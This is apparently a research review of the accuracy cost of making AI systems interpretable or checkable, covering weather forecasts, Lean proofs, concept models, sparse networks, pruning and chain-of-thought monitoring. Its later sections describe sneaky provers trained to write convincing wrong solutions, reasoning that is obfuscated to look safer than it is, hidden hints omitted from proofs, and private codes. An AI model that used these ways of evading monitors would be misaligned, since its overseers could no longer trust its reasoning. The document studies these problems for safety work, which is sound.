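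However, scoring forecasts only when a record occurred favours any model that predicts extremes too often, because its false alarms don't count. Grouping kidneys by whether they turned out to be hard to place has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues recognised this and ran further checks. When they compared the models at the same rate of catching actual records, a larger share of HRES's predicted records were real.

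*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the false alarms, using forecasts for 2022. The earlier study's first author also worked on this one. The table shows the models' results on heat records, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that were false alarms | Records predicted per actual record |
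|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

For every 1,000 actual heat records, HRES caught about 531 and raised 990 false alarms, while Aurora caught 268 and raised 112. HRES is therefore the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm:

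(990 − 112) / (732 − 469) ≈ 3.3

A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might well accept that ratio, but a company that has to shut a factory after each warning might not.

Biegert and colleagues separated how informative the forecasts were from how well calibrated they were, and found that all the models contained roughly the same information about extremes. The models differed mostly in how readily they predicted a record. This suggests that users could get more warnings from an AI model by acting on less extreme forecasts. The result fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' finding that HRES had an advantage at matched rates, though the two studies covered different years and partly different models.

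Both studies tested models that give a single forecast. AI models of this kind usually learn to minimise average error, which pushes their forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes and away from extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) instead compared ensembles in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They compared two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022.

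The error measure was the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. When forecasting records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error was 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. For ordinary hot weather, defined as the hottest tenth of past conditions, their errors were 23% and 16% lower. So the physical constraint reduced accuracy about as much on records as on ordinary heat, or slightly more.

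Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI systems. A standard statistical adjustment corrected much of this failure, cutting the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the adjusted forecasts still had worse probability scores than the AI systems.

The ranking also depends on which estimate of the actual weather is treated as the truth. Two widely used reconstructions of 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 record-breaking cases, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues based their main results on the second. When the forecasts were scored against the first, the AI systems lost most of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble did better on records three days ahead. When they were scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems were ahead again, by 10% and 7% at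 three days.

This undermines the case that physics-based models are generally better on unprecedented heat, but it doesn't show whether they are better on other extremes. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and HRES also had an advantage on wind records in the earlier comparison. Not all of these records are high-stakes cases, because each month has its own record and an unusually mild January afternoon can set a heat record without harming anyone.

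### What a proof checker verifies

In mathematics, a constraint can apply to a model's output instead of its workings. The model can find a proof by any method, as long as it writes the proof in a form that a computer can check. Some researchers train language models to write checkable solutions in ordinary prose, but a checker doesn't have to interpret a formal proof.

The most popular system for this is Lean, a programming language in which people can state theorems and write their proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates it to 2013. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes a small trusted core, called the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from what came before. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor or an AI system, and however hard it was to find.

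Lean's kernel checks proofs, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might write it in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers, but in Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the resulting statement as meaningful but reject any proof of it, because it is false. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof and readers might think the real theorem had been checked.

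OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on October 6, 2026, and about 45% came with some Lean code, according to a Xena post. The post also counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

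A more recent release has a similar gap. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers claiming that a space can have the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, but the papers claim that there are infinitely many.

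We can't infer from the missing code that harder results are less checkable. These counts don't sort the October papers by difficulty, and Xena gives the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished. Three of the papers without code have since been withdrawn, but all because of a sign error, so we can learn little from the withdrawals about how reliable the others are.

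### Does checking cost more on harder problems?

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in code that Lean can check, and this used to take years of human work. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which set out to confirm a difficult proof suggested by the mathematician Peter Scholze. The project ran from December 2020 to July 2022 and needed many contributors.

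AI systems have made formalising proofs far quicker. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had £1 million and five years to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, starting from results known in the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had formalised the whole proof in 11 days, as Buzzard describes in Xena's *FLT* (2026). By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

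In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) lists several research-level results that he and his collaborators formalised within two or three weeks, using AI agents on $200 subscriptions. The table compares four of them with the September version of Anthropic's proof.

| Result | Time | Lines of Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| A 2026 paper on fluid flow | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
| Two regularity theorems on fluid flow | about 2 days | 208,000 |
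| A 145-page paper on diffusion | about 1.5 days | 270,000 |
| The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | about 2 days | 414,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13.4 million |

The amount of code varies nearly fivefold among Armstrong's projects, but the time hardly changes. Fermat's Last Theorem needed 32 times as much code as the largest of them. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the original proof was about 129 pages long and took months to verify. But the proof relied on many earlier results, and Anthropic's agents had to formalise thousands of pages of that literature. The amount of work seems to depend heavily on how much background the proof needs, which isn't the same as how hard the proof was to discover. A brilliant two-page argument about whole numbers might take little work to formalise.

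Elapsed time can be a misleading measure of cost, because many agents can work at once. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic's 11 days cost more than his £1 million. Checking the finished proof also took a powerful computer. His own ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The table also contains only successes, so it can't show whether some results are still too hard to formalise.

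These burdens resemble a monitorability tax, in the form of extra computing, more than a loss of accuracy. People who refused to use any result without a formal proof would also face a performance tax, because they could not have used more than half of OpenAI's October papers on the day of release. That loss should shrink as formalisation takes fewer resources.

People still have to check the statement. Unlike the computing, this work falls mainly on results in specialised fields, whether or not their proofs are difficult. Fermat's Last Theorem has one of the longest formal proofs, but its statement takes only a couple of lines. Stating the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines, because Lean's main library lacks some of the definitions it needs. The checking should decrease over time, because once experts have checked a definition, everyone else can reuse it.

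The classification of finite simple groups shows how hard it can be to check that a formal theorem means what it should. The original proof covers tens of thousands of pages, and the startup Axiom Math formalised it in November 2026. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means. Xena had not found anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it.

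Formalisation can also improve accuracy. According to Quanta Magazine, Axiom reports finding 96 errors in 47 published papers while working on the classification, all apparently minor and correctable.

### Checked but not understood

A formal proof can make a result trustworthy without helping anyone understand it. Buzzard thinks mathematicians can learn essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's 13.4 million lines of code. Experts already believed the proof, and the code follows the early literature. Buzzard's own project includes writing a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts Anthropic will write one.

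The mathematician Benjamin Friedman goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards doing so as "basically an appeal to authority", and wouldn't claim to know a result is true before studying the proof personally. One could reply that most mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read. With a Lean proof, they at least no longer have to trust a few referees, only that a small program works and that the theorem was stated correctly, although Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability.

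A mathematician can understand every step of a proof without knowing how an AI system found it. The finished Lean code may omit the failed attempts and the reasons the system tried one construction instead of another. If interpretability means that people can verify the answer, a model can achieve it on some of the hardest problems in mathematics without losing accuracy. But a Lean proof isn't enough if interpretability means that people can follow how the model reached the answer, and we can't infer the tax for meeting that standard from the tax for producing the proof.

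Mathematics is also unusual in that answers can be checked before anyone relies on them. A forecaster has to wait for the day to find out whether a predicted heat record occurs, and a chemist has to make a new material to test its predicted strength. Being able to examine the model's reasoning therefore matters more for such predictions.

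## What do neural networks built for inspection lose, and on which inputs?

When nobody can check a network's answer in advance, people may want to inspect the network itself. Designers have tried to make this possible by having networks predict through named concepts, setting most of their connections to zero, and translating their internal activity into more readable features. The average penalty ranges from almost nothing to more than a hundredfold increase in computing. Researchers have rarely broken this penalty down by type of input. The most detailed breakdown comes from networks that engineers shrank to save memory and power, not to make them readable.

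### Predicting through named concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step design in which a network scores an input on a list of concepts that people have named, and a simple formula then turns the scores into a prediction. A bird classifier might score a photograph for "red breast" and "hooked beak", then rank species by a weighted sum of the scores.

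The formula uses only the concept scores, so it loses any information that the list of concepts leaves out. According to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this often lowers accuracy compared with a network trained directly on the answer. Designers can narrow the gap by adding neurons that carry unnamed information around the concepts, but then part of the prediction depends on signals that a person can't read. Information can also leak through the concept scores themselves. A score of 0.83 for "red breast" instead of 0.79 might help to identify the species for reasons unrelated to whether the bird has a red breast. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and faithful explanations. A small measured tax may therefore just mean that the prediction still depends on information outside the named concepts.

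The concept models in *AnyBottle* lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on average across six image datasets, compared with a black-box final stage on the same image network. They used 145 concepts on average. On three datasets of everyday objects and animals, they needed 27 concepts or fewer to reach 90% of their full accuracy. On skin lesions, they needed 135 to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. If a doctor had time to review only 27 concepts, the tax would probably be much larger on skin lesions than on dog breeds. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because some types of lesion are much rarer than others in the data and the black box that guided the choice of concepts was weak.

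Images within a dataset can also need different numbers of concepts. One model was 90% confident about a gorilla after two concepts, and another about a boxer dog after three, but a polar bear took 14 concepts to reach 95%. These are illustrations, and confidence isn't accuracy, but they suggest that limiting the length of explanations could concentrate the tax on hard images, because only their explanations would be cut short.

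Networks built for inspection may also lose accuracy on rare classes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested concept models on artificial data in which the class of interest was rare. Two standard designs started out less accurate than always predicting the common class, and became highly accurate only as experts corrected more of the concepts. This comparison doesn't measure an interpretability tax, because the baseline is a fixed guess rather than a black box, but it suggests that a concept model's usefulness on rare cases can depend on having an expert to correct it.

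### A language model built on concepts

*Concept Layers* (2025) proposed adding a concept layer to existing language models, partly because replacing models already in use is impractical. Madsen and colleagues instead trained a new model, Steerling-8B, on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained it further on 150 billion. At each position in a text, the model's internal state is the sum of three parts: up to 32 concepts from a library of more than 33,000 named ones, up to 128 unnamed concepts learned during training, and a remainder. Because these parts are added together, a person can see how much each concept contributed to the choice of a word.

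Madsen and colleagues tried dropping the remainder, but this reduced capability so much that they kept it. In the model from the shorter run, concepts account for about 88% of the prediction, including the unnamed ones. Part of every prediction therefore stays opaque, whereas a mixture of interpretable experts sends some cases entirely to a black box.

Steerling-8B's developers measured the average tax by training smaller models with and without the concept module at several computing budgets. Loss fell slightly faster with added computing in the models that had the module, so the tax did not grow with scale. This is partly because the concept library has a fixed size. The module accounts for most of the smallest network's parameters (82.8 million with it, 9.2 million without) but only 4% of Steerling-8B's.

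Those losses are averages over all kinds of text, but scores on separate benchmarks give a rough breakdown by difficulty. The table compares Steerling-8B with LLaDA 8B, an ordinary model that also generates text by filling in hidden words. A negative gap means Steerling-8B did better.

| Benchmark | Steerling-8B | LLaDA 8B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 70.3% | 70.5% | 0.2 |
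| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 75.9% | 73.6% | −2.3 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 52.3% | 45.9% | −6.4 |
| Ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) | 64.2% | 74.8% | 10.6 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 46.4% | 65.9% | 19.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.4% | 70.3% | 25.9 |
| Competition mathematics (Math) | 8.0% | 31.4% | 23.4 |

The gap is widest on knowledge and mathematics and small or absent on common sense, but we can't tell how much of it, if any, comes from the constraint. LLaDA used at least twice as much computing, and Steerling-8B's main training data contained little mathematics. The training recipe also has a large effect on the knowledge and mathematics scores. When Madsen and colleagues added mathematics and code during the shorter run and changed how much of each text they hid, the school mathematics score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% and academic knowledge rose by 17 points,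 with the concept module still in place.

Rarity affected control more clearly than accuracy. Developers can try to steer the model towards a topic by amplifying the corresponding concept. In the version before the shorter run, this often failed for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of steering during training, and adding some steering to the training raised the average steering scores. Still, the failures show that the readable part of a model can be less reliable on rare topics, even if the model's answers are just as good.

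### Setting most connections to zero

In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes it very hard to trace how the model reaches an output. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most of these connections have a weight of zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

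They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and a later component copies that information to the end of the string. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

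Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable capability, in both training and use. That is a tax of at least 9,900% on Leike's scale, where needing twice the computing is a 100% tax. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as challenging to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

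Other kinds of sparsity may reduce performance less. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active in part of the network, rather than the number of connections, and finds that a moderately wider network can make up for extreme sparsity. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from a trained model and simplifies the paths along which it passes information, while trying to preserve performance. In tests on GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%, so the simplified model works partly differently from the original.

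Gao and colleagues compared the losses of their sparse and ordinary models token by token. The losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two ordinary models trained from different random starting points. This shows that largely the same tokens are hard for both kinds of model. It doesn't show where the tax falls, because the correlation would be perfect whether the sparse model's loss was always 0.3 higher or always 1.5 times as high. In the first case, the tax is the same on every token. In the second, it is 0.05 on an easy token where the ordinary model's loss is 0.1, and 2 on a hard token where that loss is 4.

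The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. It did, but such lists also caused the same error in ordinary models of similar capability, so this failure on unusual inputs is not part of the interpretability tax.

Circuits are harder to read on harder tasks. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while those of the nested-list circuit have 283. Smaller components of the nested-list circuit, which Gao and colleagues left out of their description, have another 1,217. In more complex tasks, a single concept often spreads across several nodes that also do other work. A model with the same sparsity throughout may therefore be hard to follow on complex behaviour even if it is easy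 to follow on simple behaviour. Requiring equally small circuits for every task would probably mean a larger tax on the complex ones.

Individual weights are also mostly unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model briefly describe when each sampled weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

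A small, readable circuit may explain a model's ordinary behaviour but mislead on unfamiliar inputs. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested this with sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The full model chose the right pronoun 89% of the time when the two people had different genders and 81% of the time when they had the same gender. Many circuits extracted using only different-gender sentences almost always failed on same-gender ones, as if they picked the opposite of the second person's gender. The post attributes this to the method of extracting circuits, not to sparse training.

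### Translating a network's activity

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activity from those features. As with other after-the-fact explanations, there is no direct tax if people only use the features to study the original network. There is a tax when the reconstruction replaces the original activity, because anything the features miss never reaches the later parts of the network.

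OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported this test on GPT-4, a leading model at the time. With a dictionary of 16 million features, the altered model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Deleting the activity altogether also raises the loss, and researchers often report the share of that increase that reconstruction avoids. This figure is more flattering because deletion does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction avoids most of the increase.

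*Line of Sight* (2025) studied a model that answers questions about images. The share of loss recovered looked competitive with earlier work. Replacing the model's activity at image positions lowered accuracy slightly, but replacing it at every position brought accuracy close to chance. These results are broken down by part of the input rather than by difficulty, but they show that a summary figure can badly understate the damage to a particular task.

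Rare inputs may suffer most. An autoencoder learns its dictionary of features by minimising its average reconstruction error, and including a feature that appears in very few inputs barely reduces that average. This resembles the long-tail argument about memorisation. *AnyBottle* picks its concepts from such a dictionary, so it can't use a concept that the dictionary lacks. Adjusting the dictionary to the task helped most on skin lesions and on 102 kinds of flower, where general images were a poor match.

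But inspectable models don't always lose accuracy on specialised material. In *AnyBottle*, a simple classifier using tens of thousands of features scored 0.1 points below a black box on news topics and 2.5 points below it on sentences from medical abstracts. With only about 100 features, the gap on the medical sentences was almost zero. The dictionary of features evidently contained the necessary information, so the larger classifier's gap was probably due to estimation error, which the smaller, more readable one avoided.

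### What pruned networks forget

Engineers prune a network by setting its smaller weights to zero. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied which images networks classify less well after pruning. At each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They also tried storing the weights less precisely. A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. The last column gives the number of images, out of 50,000, for which the most common answer among the 30 networks changed.

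| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a new majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

About 50 classes would pass the test by chance, so the counts for 16-bit weights and 30% pruning mean little. The 637 classes at 90% pruning can't be due to chance. Some classes did better than average and others worse, but the losses were far larger than the gains. Hooker and colleagues chose the classes without looking at the results, so this is good evidence that the tax is uneven, but it doesn't show that the classes with the largest losses were the hardest.

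To measure difficulty, they checked the unpruned networks' accuracy on the images whose majority answer changed, and it was only 39.81%. But this group is chosen using the models' own answers, so it has the selection problem described earlier. When two majority answers differ, at most one can be right, which by itself lowers accuracy. The 16-bit networks are a useful null test because their accuracy was almost identical to that of the original networks. Their majority answer still differed from the original on 2,019 images. Many of the 5,136 images may therefore be borderline cases on which any two groups of networks would disagree.

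These images probably don't account for the whole tax either. They make up 10.27% of the test set, so if the heavily pruned networks had got every one of them wrong, the loss would have been:

0.1027 × 39.81 ≈ 4.1 points

That equals the entire drop in accuracy. If the pruned networks still got a fifth of these images right, the loss on them would be about 2 points, or half the total. The tax would still be concentrated, because the group's share of the loss would be nearly five times its share of the cases.

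In a study, 85 people judged that 44% of the images whose answers changed after pruning required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. This supports the idea that pruning removes detail. However, 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. A changed answer on a mislabeled or multi-object image may not be a real loss. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to blurred or noisy images and to a separate set of naturally confusing photographs. This is better evidence of a tax on atypical cases.

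*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) makes a similar claim about language models. It removed the smallest weights of trained models in a single step and varied task difficulty both within a task and across tasks. It concludes that pruning "irreversibly and monotonically" impairs difficult tasks, meaning that the damage is permanent and grows as more weights are removed. The models differed only in the removed weights, so the comparison isolates the contribution of those weights well, but the models are now several generations old.

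### How far pruning applies to readable networks

Hooker and colleagues' networks are a reasonable guide to weight-sparse transformers in one respect. Researchers trained both kinds of network while gradually setting the smallest weights to zero, which gave the networks time to adapt. The single-step removal of weights in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* is less similar and might do damage that training under the sparsity constraint would avoid.

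Readable networks are much sparser than the pruned ones, though. Removing 90% of a network's weights still leaves it unreadable, while in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models 99.9% of the weights are zero. If the damage to hard cases keeps growing with sparsity, the pruning studies understate how much readable networks lose. But pruning studies keep the network the same size, and designers of readable networks can make theirs wider. When Gao and colleagues widened their models without adding nonzero weights, the models became both more capable and more readable. The extra width might restore performance on hard cases along with the average, or it might mostly help with common ones.

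Pruning results are weaker evidence about concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders, because these limit which information can pass through a network, not how many connections it has. A concept model with the right concepts could do well on a rare bird that a network misclassifies after pruning, but it could fail on a common bird if it lacked the right concept.

An experiment could settle the question for weight-sparse models. Researchers would take a sparse model and an ordinary one with the same average loss, as Gao and colleagues did to compare circuits. They would use a separate panel of models to rate each token's difficulty, and compare the two models' losses on easy and hard tokens and on common and rare ones. Because the average losses are equal, any extra loss on hard tokens would have to be offset by lower loss on easy ones. OpenAI has released the weights of its sparse models,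 so outside researchers could do much of this without repeating the expensive training.

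## Does readable reasoning cost language models most on hard problems?

Most developers of language models leave the network opaque and read its chain of thought instead. The interpretability tax is then the accuracy a model loses by having to write readable reasoning. The size of that tax is a separate question from whether reasoning is less readable on hard problems. A model could keep all of its accuracy and still write reasoning that is hard to follow whenever a problem is difficult. The tax would then be zero, but monitors would be least useful on the hard cases.

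Researchers have mostly measured the tax as an average. They have compared readability on easy and hard problems more often, with conflicting results.

### The game between provers and a verifier

The legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured comes from a game between two language models. The smaller one, the verifier, reads a solution to a school mathematics problem and scores how likely it is to be correct. The larger one, the prover, writes the solutions, and a prompt tells it which of two roles to play. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round of training has three steps:

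1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins with fresh copies of both models.

The sneaky prover is meant to stop the verifier from trusting solutions that merely look good. In later rounds, this prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions.

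Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and were correct much more often.

But the helpful prover was still less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, so the model trained for legibility made twice as many errors. Kirchner and colleagues did not break down the tax by problem difficulty, and they used only one dataset, which they describe as relatively easy.

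One experiment gives some reason to expect a larger tax on harder problems. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier was too limited to check the work at all, although they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If so, a verifier of fixed ability would reach that limit sooner on harder problems, and the prover would have to simplify its solution further or lose the reward.

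### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee split the prover in two to test Kirchner and colleagues' idea of separating a model's working from its proof. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution into a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator learns to write convincing proofs of wrong answers. It is given the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

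The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the problems, so it changed about two answers. Kim and Lee did not report the tax on hard problems separately, but this limits how large that tax could be. Even if both changed answers had been right and were among the hardest tenth of the problems, the tax on that tenth would be only about 2 percentage points.

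The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably overstates the benefit of splitting the prover. In the ordinary game, Kim and Lee's model had no room to think before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old by current standards. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2, released in 2023.

More importantly, the solver stays opaque. Suppose it picked an answer because of a hint in the prompt. The translator could write a valid proof of that answer without mentioning the hint. A reader could then trust the answer without knowing how the solver reached it, much like a mathematician reading a formal proof in Lean.

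We also don't know how legible the translations are to people. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but ran no tests with human readers. Hard problems are a particular concern because the solver gets more of them wrong. The translator has to keep the wrong answer, so catching the error depends on the verifier spotting the flaw in the proof. A cautious user who accepted only the answers whose proofs convince the verifier would also lose some correct answers, probably more on hard problems, and the accuracy figures in the table don't include that loss.

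### Paying in computing instead of accuracy

In December 2025, OpenAI described a monitorability tax that comes from choosing a different model rather than training one to write differently. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, then gave them the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and measured how well a monitor could tell what the model was doing.

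The monitorability score is the share of cases with some property, such as cheating, that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating cases and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72.

The tax arises when a developer runs a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. This takes more computing and sometimes slightly reduces capability. Answers may also take longer, but OpenAI did not count that delay.

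Capability here is the average pass rate on three benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming. Two models with the same average could succeed on different problems. Longer thinking might help the small model with a long calculation but not with a chemistry question that depends on a fact it never learned. OpenAI did not report the comparison by problem difficulty. It also trained each model only once, and the results for one medium-sized model noticeably departed from the pattern of the others.

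This exchange may not be available on the hardest problems. OpenAI describes replacing a large model running at *low* effort with a smaller one that thinks for longer. Someone with a very hard problem would want the largest model at high effort, and a smaller model may not be able to match that however long it thinks. If so, the developer can gain monitorability on ordinary problems by using more compute, but has to give up capability to gain it on the hardest ones. The capability tax would then be concentrated on the hardest problems, although OpenAI's averages can't confirm this.

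With another of OpenAI's methods, developers ask a model a follow-up question after it has answered, such as whether it used a hint or did anything suspicious, and the monitor reads the reasoning that the question prompts. On average across four OpenAI models, this made behaviour easier to monitor, especially when the original reasoning was brief. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers. The follow-up questions take extra computing, but developers could choose to ask them only in high-stakes cases.

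### Does training for monitorability reduce accuracy?

Some methods seem to improve monitorability without reducing accuracy. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training a model to produce safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safer than it is, even if nobody trains on the reasoning directly. The model may generalize from producing safe-looking answers to producing safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem, and these improved both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training.

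Other results show a trade-off that depends on the training data. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. When they trained the smaller one only to follow detailed instructions, its reasoning became easier to monitor but its performance fell substantially. Adding mathematics, code and science to the training data raised the peak monitorability score from 0.39 to 0.50, and most of the models trained on these subjects became more capable.

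Xiong and colleagues also varied how many tokens the smaller model could write during training on mathematics. Doubling the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 slightly improved performance but lowered the average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. A developer who kept the shorter limit to make monitoring easier would give up a little performance. This differs from OpenAI's finding that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer, but OpenAI varied the length of reasoning when the models were in use, not during training.

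Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested the most direct approach, which is to reward reasoning that carries information about the answer. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The method compares how likely an answer is after its own chain with how likely it is on average after all the chains. If the probability is 0.9 after its own chain and 0.3 on average, the reward is the logarithm of 0.9/0.3, or about 1.1, before an adjustment for the answer's length. The reward is zero if the answer is equally likely after every chain.

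The reward stops rising once a chain of thought is informative enough, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. Training also penalizes the model for changing which answers follow from a given chain of thought, because the model could otherwise invent a private code.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which saved compute but left out steps that a monitor might need. They then applied their method to restore those steps. An AI judge scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed these scores in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The table combines the two into one monitorability score.

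| Benchmark | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 17.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 27.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 19.8% |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved, showing no sign of a performance tax even on competition mathematics. The remaining drawback was extra computing, because the model had to write more again.

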